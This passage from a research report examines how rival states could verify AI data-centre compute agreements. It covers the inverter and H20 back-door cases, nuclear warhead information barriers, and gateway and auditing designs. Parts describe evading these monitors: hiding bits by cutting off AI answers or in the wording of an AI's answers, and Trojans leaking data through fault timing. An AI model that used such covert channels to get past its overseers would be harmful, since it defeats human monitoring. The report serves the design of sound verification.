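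The prover can defend itself with readings from its own meter, but other countries may not know which meter is right. A third meter from another supplier would help. If the parties always use the middle reading, one false meter cannot push the result outside the range of the two accurate ones.

The prover also needs proof of what the verifier's meter sent. A message authentication code cannot provide this, because the verifier has the same secret key as the meter and could attach a valid code to a made-up reading. A digital signature is better, but only if the verifier kept no copy of the meter's signing key, which is hard to establish if the verifier built the meter. The parties could avoid relying on that key by both signing a record of each message on the day it arrives. Neither party could later replace the reading with another, though the signatures would not show that it was accurate.

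A hostile gateway could also create false evidence against an honest prover by dropping its answers. A dishonest prover might send hidden information by choosing when to cut off an AI's answer and blaming a hardware fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day, and that cutting off one answer at a chosen point could convey about 13 bits. They propose looking for suspicious failure rates, but answers dropped by the gateway could look the same. The prover would need a splitter on each side of the gateway to show that the answers went in complete.

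They also suggest that the gateway could add fake failures to drown out any hidden message. This would be unattractive to the prover, because its customers would lose some answers by design and real sabotage would be harder to notice among the fake failures.

### Hidden radios in solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Because the power flows through it, an inverter can affect that power much more than a clamp-on meter can. Many inverters also accept remote commands for maintenance.

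Reuters reported in May 2025, in an article reprinted by TechCentral, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries. Such devices could let an attacker get around the firewalls that utilities use to block direct communication with China. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity that an industry group linked to Chinese-made inverters.

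The evidence for the hidden devices was thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

The US Department of Energy later had about 30 inverters inspected. Its unpublished January 2026 report found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions, according to Nichola Groom, who saw the report for Reuters. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. A likely explanation in the report, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), is that documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has activated.

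This result weakens the original story but does not rule out a back door. If 10 per cent of all inverters had contained a hidden radio, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance that a random sample of 30 included none of them. If only 1 per cent had contained one, the chance would have been 74 per cent. The department itself warned that supply-chain threats remained. An attacker could also use a radio that the manufacturer had left switched off for innocent reasons, if they found a way to activate it.

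American regulators then restricted inverters without waiting for proof of a hidden device. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, so new models cannot get its authorisation. A notice from the FCC (2026) narrowed the entry in August to inverters that can feed the public grid and that contain, or are designed to accept, a part for remote communication or control. The Department of War had advised that inverters with no connection to the grid could cause only local damage.

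The new definition depends mainly on what an inverter could do, so regulators do not have to find a Trojan. It does, however, exempt models that meet certain American manufacturing rules. A prover could likewise refuse any sensor that has a radio, even an inactive one, or a connection to the facility's control systems.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, an AI chip the American company designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who believed Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over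 H20 chip security risks* (2025) states that the regulator also asked Nvidia for supporting evidence.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. In a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a remote off switch would be dangerous for everyone because hackers could find and use it. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia also distinguished a permanent hardware switch from optional software that a customer controls, such as a function for finding a lost phone.

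These are good reasons for Nvidia not to build a back door, but they give a buyer no way to check that it hasn't. A government could also force a company to act against its own interests. The H20 is far too complex for a buyer to rule out a hidden switch by testing or by examining its circuits.

The regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a back door. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities, citing security, told companies not to buy the H20, and that Nvidia stopped making it. It attributes China's wider rejection of American chips largely to other motives, including support for Chinese chipmakers and fear that Washington would cut off supplies again. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Beijing has also been slow to approve purchases of the more powerful H200, and that Nvidia now sells only small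 amounts of it to China.

China's refusal to buy the chips is therefore weak evidence that it had found something wrong with them. A prover that wanted to escape an agreement could make a similar accusation against a harmless sensor. The verifier could rebut the accusation fairly easily if the sensor was a ring with a few resistors and a fuse, but would struggle if the sensor was a gateway full of advanced chips.

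## What did nuclear inspectors achieve when they faced the same problem?

The silo sensors that Simmons studied only had to report whether a missile was present. To confirm that a rival has dismantled a nuclear warhead, an inspector has to measure the warhead itself, one of the most closely guarded objects a state owns. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build a measuring instrument that both the host (the prover) and the inspector (the verifier) could trust.

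### Why measuring a warhead gives away its design

An inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a warhead and not a dummy. The plutonium in many warheads gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector can count the rays at each energy to identify the isotopes present (variants of an element with different atomic weights) and their proportions. Neutron measurements can show how much plutonium there is, and images can show its shape.

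The host most wants to hide the amount, composition and position of the nuclear material, which *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes as especially sensitive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries build weapons, so a host could break the treaty just by showing an inspector the readings.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, which uses equipment and procedures to separate the detector from the inspector. The barrier compares the secret readings with an agreed standard and shows only the result, for example as a green or red light. The standard can be a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or a template (a stored measurement of a warhead of the same type).

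*Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) warns that every connection across the barrier could leak, including power cables and error messages. Even the radiation badges that inspectors wear for safety could record secret data. A detector may also hold secrets after it has measured a real warhead, so the inspector can no longer examine it and the manufacturer's engineers can no longer repair it. Later designs try to avoid this by keeping secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

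A yes-or-no answer can still reveal something. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues modelled the inspection of an object containing caesium and one of two other isotopes in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (2020). The host wanted to hide which of the two isotopes was present, which is one bit of information. With one setting of the barrier, the answer "valid" or "invalid" could reveal nearly 0.8 bits of that secret in the worst case. Accepting a narrower range of readings reduced the leak to almost nothing. The answer reveals nothing only if it is statistically independent of the secret, but a warhead's secret properties are often what distinguish it from a fake.

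The host also has to fix the question in advance. If an inspector could choose a new mass limit for each measurement, each answer could halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

### Certification and authentication

The host has to certify that the barrier does not leak secrets, and the inspector has to authenticate the barrier's results. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) consider either task fairly easy by itself.

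The two tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A barrier that hides the warhead's secrets also hides most of the information the inspector could use to check the answer.

So far, hosts have been more successful than inspectors. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) mentions an American information barrier that the United States certified for use on a secret object in front of Russian visitors, who had no way to authenticate it. Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet successfully authenticated any information barrier.

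This is partly encouraging for a prover, because certification is the half of the problem it cares about. But the Americans were certifying an American device, so they did not have to show that a rival's electronics were harmless. A prover would have to show that if the verifier had built the sensor.

Inspectors have good reason to distrust a device that the host has built. In Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967, the players acting as hosts altered an instrument so that it gave false purity readings. According to Cliff and colleagues, only 4 per cent of cheating was detected. The exercise's final report suggested that this rate might still deter a cheat, since someone who tried 20 times would have about a 56 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But a 4 per cent risk would not deter a state that needed to cheat only once.

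### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the IAEA monitor nuclear material the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while it was still in the form of secret weapon parts. Their experts considered every available way to measure plutonium and concluded that each could expose secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

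They therefore agreed on three attributes that a barrier would check:

- the container holds plutonium
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, as in weapons-grade material
- the mass of plutonium is above a minimum agreed for each facility

The experts built and demonstrated a prototype that used gamma rays to identify the plutonium and measure its isotopes, and combined these readings with neutron counts to find its mass. The IAEA would have learned far less than it does in a normal inspection, but the parties accepted the method as a basis for verification. The method would not have shown that an object came from a warhead, because any large enough piece of weapons-grade plutonium would pass. The parties had left out that harder question because they thought the security risks of answering it were too high.

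The parties did not settle how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the states might need 18 months to review it. The parties preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would then take away a sample of them to examine while the rest stayed under seal.

The initiative ended in 2002 without coming into force, after nearly 200 meetings. Politics was a large part of the reason. New governments in Washington and Moscow had other priorities, and Russia's representative could not get permission to negotiate an agreement. The countries also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first.

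### The British and Norwegian barrier

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to design a barrier together, the first time a nuclear-armed state had worked on warhead verification with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using simple commercial parts. Before an inspection, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the one removed. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

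They tested it in 2008 and 2009 in an exercise at a Norwegian nuclear site. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, so that no real secrets were at risk. Their mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The barrier detected the expected signal all four times they used it, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole dismantling process. They could not confirm that the first object had been a genuine bomb, because the barrier checked only for the presence of radioactive material.

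The exercise is weak evidence that such a barrier would work between rivals. Nobody tried to cheat, and authenticating and certifying the equipment properly was too difficult, so the two sides only pretended to do it. The barrier also left the connection to the detector unprotected. The detector receives the full secret signal, so someone could steal or alter the data before it reaches the barrier's software.

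The host also lost control of the measurements, with no hidden electronics involved. Its staff were supposed to take every measurement, but after a misunderstanding they let the inspectors do it and sometimes left them alone. Some of the inspectors' detectors had no barrier, so a dishonest inspector could have used one on the bomb.

The two countries later adapted the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and tests of an improved calculation on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a compiler must translate it for the processor. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the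 processor runs. The paper describes the barrier as a research tool and warns that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

### Sharing the work between the two sides

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2012 to satisfy both sides at once:

1. Both sides design the system together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take away.
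4. The inspector examines the copies it took away, by any method it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host examines every copy before the inspector picks one, so the choice doesn't matter to the host. The inspector never examines the working copy in private, but the host cannot know in advance which copy will be used.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three others apart. If the host tampers with one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use it. The host's best strategy is to tamper with two. There is then a 13 per cent chance that the inspector will use an altered copy without discovering the tampering, and a 53 per cent chance that the inspector will find an altered copy in the laboratory. These figures assume that the laboratory examination always detects tampering and that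 nobody can swap the working copy after the inspector chooses it.

The second assumption depends on seals, cameras and guards. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often propose random selection without understanding its practical difficulties well. They also knew of no thorough study of which joint tests a host could allow. Vavrek and colleagues later tried one candidate, fuzz testing, on a radiation sensor. The procedure MacArthur and colleagues describe applies only if both sides want the agreement to succeed. They add that a host has less reason to abuse its position if it will be the inspector on the next visit.

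*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a single device divided between the host and the inspector. A "red" side processes the secret data, and a "black" side receives only the non-secret result. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the program that runs on that hardware. Each party also supplies its own black side.

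The host therefore knows that the part handling its secrets contains no hidden radio, and the inspector knows which calculation that part is supposed to perform. The inspector still has to check whether the host's chip contains a Trojan that ignores the inspector's program and always reports a pass. The host has to check whether the program hides information in the result or its timing, but it can read the program before running it, and it controls the hardware through which any message would have to leave.

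For a data centre, this arrangement would protect the prover better than a sealed device supplied by the verifier, because reading a program is much easier than examining a finished chip. The verifier would have the harder task of checking the prover's chip.

### A processor from the 1970s

Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, reported that almost 30 years of research had produced several prototypes but no widely accepted system. One of his proposals was to use a processor so old that its designers could not have planned to spy on a warhead inspection. He and his colleagues built a barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 chip used in early home computers such as the Apple II.

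Even if the design is old, someone could later tamper with the hardware by putting a modern chip inside an old chip's package. But the 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, with features several thousand nanometres wide, so an inspector who opened a sample could see its circuits with an ordinary optical microscope. The features on the 28-nanometre chip, where some of Puschner's searches failed, were far too small to see this way.

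The barrier compares a warhead with a template, which the host stores as holes in a punched card. The template consists of 12 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in a different energy range. The numbers take up 288 of the card's 512 bits. Another 208 bits are padding that the host can choose freely, and the last 16 help detect reading errors.

Before the first inspection, the machine reads the card and displays a hash of its contents. At later inspections, the inspector checks that the hash is the same. The padding protects the template from being guessed. The secret is never stored in permanent electronic memory, and a simple electromechanical device can read the card.

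During an inspection, the detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes. If *N* is the measured count in an energy range and *T* is the template's count, the machine adds up the following score over all 12 ranges:

(*N* − *T*)² / *T*

An object passes if its total score is below 30. For example, if the template had 20,000 counts in one range and the detector recorded 19,000, that range alone would add 50 to the score and the object would fail. Chance variation would make a genuine object fail about once in 1,000 measurements. In a test with a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, all 100 repeated measurements passed easily.

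Glaser and colleagues also suggest covering the card with a mask that has a few holes. The host could then show, for instance, that the count in one range is below 8,192 without showing the exact number. The inspector would have more evidence that the machine was working, and the host could decide how much to reveal. If the host were willing to publish the whole template, the parties would not need a barrier.

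Recent researchers still treat trust in electronics as an unsolved problem. Brotz and colleagues call trust in the measurement system a major challenge. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. That limit would rule out almost every modern chip but not the 6502, whose features are larger.

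### Measurements that never record the secret

An information barrier has to protect secret data because its detector records them. Some physicists have looked for measurements in which the detector never records the secret data. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers use to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one such method at Princeton. The host first secretly loads each detector in a set with a starting count. The inspector then shines neutrons through an object onto the detectors. The host chooses the starting counts so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The table gives an invented example with three detectors.

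| Detector | Starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 | 900 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,050 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees a total of about 1,000 everywhere, which reveals nothing about the warhead's shape. The host must also prevent the random variation in the totals from revealing the secret. Neutron counts vary by roughly their square root, so a count of 300 typically varies by about 17. If the starting count were exactly 700, the total would also vary by only about 17, and an inspector who saw many totals could work out the 300. The host therefore gives the starting count the random variation of a real measurement. The total then varies by about 32, as any count of 1,000 would, whatever the warhead contributed.

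A dishonest host could choose starting counts that make a fake pass, so the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on a trusted warhead and which on the object under inspection. If one set works only for a fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use it on the trusted warhead and see the mismatch. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the same idea using photographic films that already carry an inverse image, so that a correct match produces a flat grey. Each repetition halves the host's chance of cheating undetected, to less than one in 1,000 after ten rounds.

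*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the method. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) objects that the inspector must stay away from the detectors while they hold the secret starting counts, and therefore loses control of much of the measurement.

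Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, needs no starting counts. A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of holes, and the two objects stand on opposite sides of the cylinder. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so whenever a hole lets radiation through from part of one object, the cylinder blocks radiation from the same part of the other object. If the objects are identical, the detector's count stays constant apart from random variation. The inspector can therefore operate the detector and watch the data live.

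In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the count stayed constant for two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide and changed for two different objects. The method protects the secret only while the objects line up. A slight misalignment could reveal their outlines, according to Peter Marleau, the physicist who led the work. The team suggests reducing the data to a single number as it arrives, so nobody could reconstruct an outline from it, but this would bring back some electronics that the host has to trust.

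In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed physically encrypting the measurement. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies, so a neutron beam that has passed through a warhead carries a fingerprint of the warhead's contents. Physical encryption mixes this fingerprint with another secret before the beam reaches the detector, for example by placing material known only to the host in the beam's path.

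Suppose a warhead absorbs 300 units at one energy and the host's material absorbs 450. The detector registers a loss of 750, and the inspector cannot tell how much came from the warhead. A second warhead of the same type, behind the same material, will also give 750. But if the host used that material with a different type of warhead and the loss was 800, the inspector would learn that this type absorbs 50 units more than the first. In Hecla and Danagoulian's simulations, their system revealed nothing about the warhead's isotopes or shape and readily exposed fakes.

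All these comparisons need a template, an object that the inspector already accepts as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested a related method, notes that every such measurement depends on an authentic template. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the inspector could choose a warhead from a missile as the template. A state would be unlikely to keep fake warheads on its missiles just in case an inspector chose one.

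The 2026 neutron-beam paper still uses electronics but no digital chips in the barrier, which would make it much easier for both sides to inspect. Fast neutrons reach a detector before slow ones, so their arrival times reveal the contents of an object. An analogue circuit measures only the neutrons that arrive during agreed time intervals. The paper reports that this was enough to distinguish highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium, without revealing other information about the isotopes.

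### What carries over to data centres

A simple power meter could use many of these methods. The parties could design it together, choose among copies at random, keep no secrets in permanent memory and let the prover supply the hardware. A 6502 processor could easily calculate an hourly average. But a network tap that receives 100 gigabytes per second needs the kind of chip that nuclear researchers have tried to avoid, because a 6502 running at a million clock ticks per second would have to handle 100,000 bytes in each tick.

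The zero-knowledge methods are harder to transfer because they test whether two objects match. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, but there is no standard training run to compare the others with. A rule that limits the size of training runs instead requires measuring the total computing used. The Trilateral Initiative's attributes are a closer model, since checking for more than an agreed mass of plutonium resembles checking for less than an agreed amount of computing.

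Data centres are also harder to monitor because a sensor might run there for years, whereas a warhead inspection can take minutes, with both sides in the room, and the host can then switch the machine off. Over years, a Trojan could stay dormant until triggered, and a slow leak could add up. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, reports that the British and Norwegian teams relied on their seals only for short periods and thought that longer periods would need new ideas. The IAEA's permanent instruments in nuclear power plants are a better precedent for continuous monitoring, but they do not have to hide a warhead's design from the inspector.

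The designers of these barriers worried mainly about leaks and false readings. A radiation detector beside a container can do little to affect the plant around it, so nuclear verification research offers much less help against sabotage than against leaks.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, and argued that preparation could reduce the problems of checking AI chips to ones that states have managed before. But those systems mostly tracked nuclear material, missiles and test explosions. Reinhardt and colleagues note that inspectors under the two START treaties between Washington and Moscow used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects were not nuclear, and never measured a warhead. The good record shows that states can verify a great deal without solving the information-barrier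 problem, but it is little evidence of whether they can solve it.

An AI agreement could copy that approach by choosing rules that need only simple measurements. It could also begin with a limited system, as Baker recommends. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of the more sensitive long-range ones. States could similarly start with power meters and gain some years of experience before deciding whether to accept a gateway.

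## How do current designs for AI data centres deal with the problem?

Designers have tried two ways to deal with the conflict between the prover and the verifier. Some want a device that both parties can examine thoroughly enough to trust. Others assume that neither party will ever trust the other's chips, so they arrange the equipment to let each party check everything the other's chips send out.

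### A device that both parties examine

Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same design for each sensor. The design should be as simple as possible and open for anyone to read, and engineers from both sides might develop it together. The prover would oversee the sensors' manufacture, scan them to check that they matched the design and contained nothing extra, and take a random sample apart. It would also physically limit what the sensors could send, and how much.

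A shared design discourages a state from building a hidden weakness into it, because the state would have to install the same design at home. But the state could still alter the units it ships to a rival.

The verifier would get similar assurances. It could choose suppliers it trusts, examine the devices itself, and seal them in cases that show tampering.

To check a chip against its design, inspectors have to compare the silicon with the layout, then establish that the layout contains the published circuit and nothing else. They could do the second step by running the design software again, but it may not produce the same layout twice. Designing a modern chip can also occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, though a small sensor chip would need far fewer.

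A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and removing them one at a time is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many chips at once and stripping each down to a different layer. This would quickly reveal a change that affected the whole batch. It is much worse at finding a single altered chip, because even if the sample included that chip, inspectors would see only one of its layers.

Watching the factory could help. Someone with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because the company's software requires several approvals. This is less reassuring if a government ordered the change.

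Software updates are another weak point, because whoever holds the key that authorises them could later install a different program on every sensor. The parties therefore need a way to cancel that key, or a device that accepts no updates.

Baker and colleagues mark all of these hardware checks as challenging. They expect a full scan to be harder for chips that analyse evidence than for devices that only collect it.

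Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal for a more ambitious device of this kind. According to Baker and colleagues, early versions emphasised a tamper-proof case around a whole AI server, which would block forbidden work. A later version uses network taps to compare the data passing between chips with the prover's declarations.

In a FlexHEG, both parties have to trust the same processor. It reads the prover's data, checks whether the prover has broken the rules and, in the early versions, can stop the server. A Trojan in that processor would be ideally placed to steal data or sabotage the facility. The most thorough taps would have to monitor the links between individual AI chips, which would mean redesigning fast, proprietary hardware, and a processor fast enough to keep up with those links would be very hard to inspect.

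Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the danger of sabotage when AI chips must regularly receive a new licence to keep working. Some of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all messages to and from those chips. The verifier could then see every licence but could not refuse one. The prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone disabled the others.

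Another proposed arrangement needs less shared trust. The verifier supplies and runs a small group of computers to analyse the evidence, while the prover controls the room around them. The prover blocks radio signals, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limits what the computers can send out. If the prover knows which tests the verifier will run, it can predict part of the result and check that the outgoing message contains nothing unexpected.

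### One packet through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues rely much more heavily on this kind of prediction. They call their gateway the Secure Gateway Device. Suppose a customer has asked a chatbot a question, and a server in the data centre sends back one packet of the answer. The packet leads to the following steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the parts of the packet's header in which the prover could hide a message.
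2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it to the customer on a fixed schedule.
3. A hash processor receives a copy of the contents and computes one hash for a group of packets.
4. The prover's re-timing circuit receives the hash and sends it to the verifier as a new signal.
5. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier.
6. The prover calculates the hash from its own record of the traffic and compares the two.

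The rewriting is complicated because both ends must still be able to match packets to the connection. The customer's computer labels the connection with a port number, such as 50,001. When the question arrives, the gateway replaces this number with a random one, such as 41,377, and stores the pair in a table. The server addresses its answer to port 41,377, and the gateway changes this back to 50,001.

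The gateway also replaces the 32-bit number from which a computer starts counting the data it sends. If it replaces 1,000 with 9,000, it has to add 8,000 to the number in every later packet and subtract 8,000 from every acknowledgement that comes back. Each connection takes about 200 bytes of memory.

Without the rewriting, the prover could hide about 15 bits in its choice of port whenever one of its machines opened a connection. The rewriting therefore protects the verifier, while the way the gateway handles the hash protects the prover.

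| Part | Who supplies it | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generators | One from each party | Both commit to their numbers before revealing them |
| Rewriting circuit | Either party | Both watch its output through splitters |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recalculates each hash |
| Re-timing circuit | Prover | The verifier's processor compares what it sent with what came out |
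| Splitters and isolators | Either party | Both inspect them |

Because the prover recalculates each hash, it does not need to know what is inside the verifier's chip. Even a Trojan that no microscope could find would have to send either the correct hash, which reveals nothing extra, or a wrong one, which the prover would notice.

Cankaya and colleagues would build the hash processor from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner configures its circuits after manufacture. The manufacturer cannot know where the important circuits will be, which makes a useful Trojan harder to plant. They calculate that about 13 per cent of a $4,000 FPGA could hash 410 gigabits per second.

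The prover has to record exactly which data each hash covers so that it can later produce that data. In one of the paper's examples, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 AI chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. But the drives would hold a year of customers' answers, which would make them attractive to thieves.

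Recalculation works less well for power readings, so with meters the parties would have to rely more on the shared, open design that Baker and colleagues recommend.

### What could a malicious verifier still do?

The hash processor reads the prover's traffic, so a Trojan inside it would have access to a lot of sensitive data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, considers how a malicious verifier might get that data out. The verifier could use the fibre that carries the hashes, find another signal that crosses the facility's boundary, or recruit the inspectors and guards.

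A single false hash sent over the fibre could carry a whole encryption key, so the prover's re-timing circuit would have to hold back each hash until the prover had checked it.

The verifier would then receive nothing instead of a false hash, but the gap would still convey information. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit, and concludes that the parties must agree on a fault budget in advance. If a device exceeds its budget, they investigate.

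The one-bit figure is too low if the verifier can see which hash is missing. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a site with 100,000 AI chips sends up to 200 million packets per second. At 150 packets per hash, that is about 115 billion hashes a day. A Trojan that could spoil any one of them would convey nearly 37 bits by choosing which one.

The prover can reduce this leak by releasing hashes in batches and withholding the whole batch if any hash in it is wrong. The table shows the effect with a budget of one fault a day for the whole site.

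| How the prover releases hashes | Places where a fault could fall each day | Most that the faults can carry | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 115 billion | 37 bits per day | 7 days |
| In one-second batches | 86,400 | 16 bits per day | 16 days |
| In hourly batches | 24 | 4.6 bits per day | 8 weeks |
| In daily batches | 1 | 1 bit per day | 37 weeks |

The verifier loses more evidence in a fault when batches are larger. A dishonest prover could blame the hash processor for a fault and so erase the record of an hour of forbidden traffic. Both parties therefore have a reason to keep the budget small.

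A second hash processor from a third country would help. Cankaya suggests building taps from several devices with different supply chains. The prover could then forward a hash from either processor, as long as it matched the prover's own calculation. The verifier would see a gap only if both processors failed at the same time, so it could not send a message by sabotaging its own processor.

Cankaya also wants the taps to sign their hashes. The taps would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, to avoid creating a subliminal channel.

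The larger leaks that Cankaya and colleagues estimate would come from the prover and threaten the verifier. They calculate that a prover with 200,000 AI chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in the wording of its AI's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate does not apply to what the verifier's own processor could steal, since that processor does not write the answers.

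### Checking what is behind the hashes

A hash commits the prover to its records, but someone still has to check the records to see whether the prover has obeyed the rules. Cankaya extends the gateway's method to this task by adding an auditing area inside the prover's data centre. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

The taps become simpler, with fixed circuits and no software, and they do not interpret the contents of packets. They also do not attach a time to each hash, because the last digits of the time could hide a message. Instead, both parties record the time when each hash arrives.

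The auditing area contains at least three groups of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. An audit works like this:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to check through a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic and its account of what the traffic was for.
3. Each group of computers hashes the traffic and confirms that the hashes match.
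4. Each group repeats the AI calculation to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
5. Each group runs the agreed software to look for violations.
6. The groups compare their verdicts, and a message leaves only if they agree.

The prover then rebuilds the outgoing signal, and both parties receive a copy. If nothing is wrong, the message can contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If there is a violation, the message can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

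A Trojan in the verifier's computers could not add anything to this message, because the other two groups would disagree and nothing would leave. The Trojan could still cause a disagreement on purpose, so disagreements also count towards the fault budget.

The groups must not share a weakness, or one attack could make all three give the same false verdict. Cankaya therefore wants them to have different hardware and mostly different software. An earlier research system, SAFER PATH, used a similar idea, but its prototype had 30 identical processor cores on one FPGA, so it did not test whether different hardware gives better protection.

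Repeating an AI calculation quickly takes advanced AI chips, which nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that each party put a small, simple computer in charge of a machine that uses these chips. The small computer sends the AI machine the question but not the answer that the prover recorded. A compromised AI machine therefore cannot copy the answer and has to do the calculation. The small computer then compares the machine's answer with the recorded one.

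The screening software needs as much scrutiny as the hardware. Suppose a program reported a violation whenever a particular bit of the model's weights was 1. All three groups of computers would run it correctly and agree on the verdict, and the verifier would learn the bit. Cankaya suggests that the equipment could run only programs that both parties have signed, but the prover's experts would still have to spot a leak like this before signing.

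The verifier's choice of hashes is also an incoming message. At the rate in the earlier example, a year's records would contain about 42 trillion hashes, so choosing one conveys about 45 bits, which is enough to trigger a hidden function in the verifier's computers. The parties could choose the hashes by a coin-flip protocol instead, but then the verifier could not follow up a tip about a particular day.

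The verifier's computers in this area would handle readable weights, training data and customers' messages. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter here. The area might fit into three server racks, so strict shielding and guarding would be more practical than for a whole data centre.

Cankaya would replace the auditing area with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical for this purpose. The prover could then show that its records followed the rules without putting the records into the verifier's computers. The verifier's taps would still read the traffic, so the prover would still have to check the taps' output.

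### Guards, false alarms and control of traffic

Neither design removes the need for guards. Cankaya expects people or equipment to continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the tap cables and the outer fence. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts.

Guards and inspectors create a new risk for the prover because the verifier might recruit them. Cankaya suggests teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, where the host's staff accompany the inspectors at all times.

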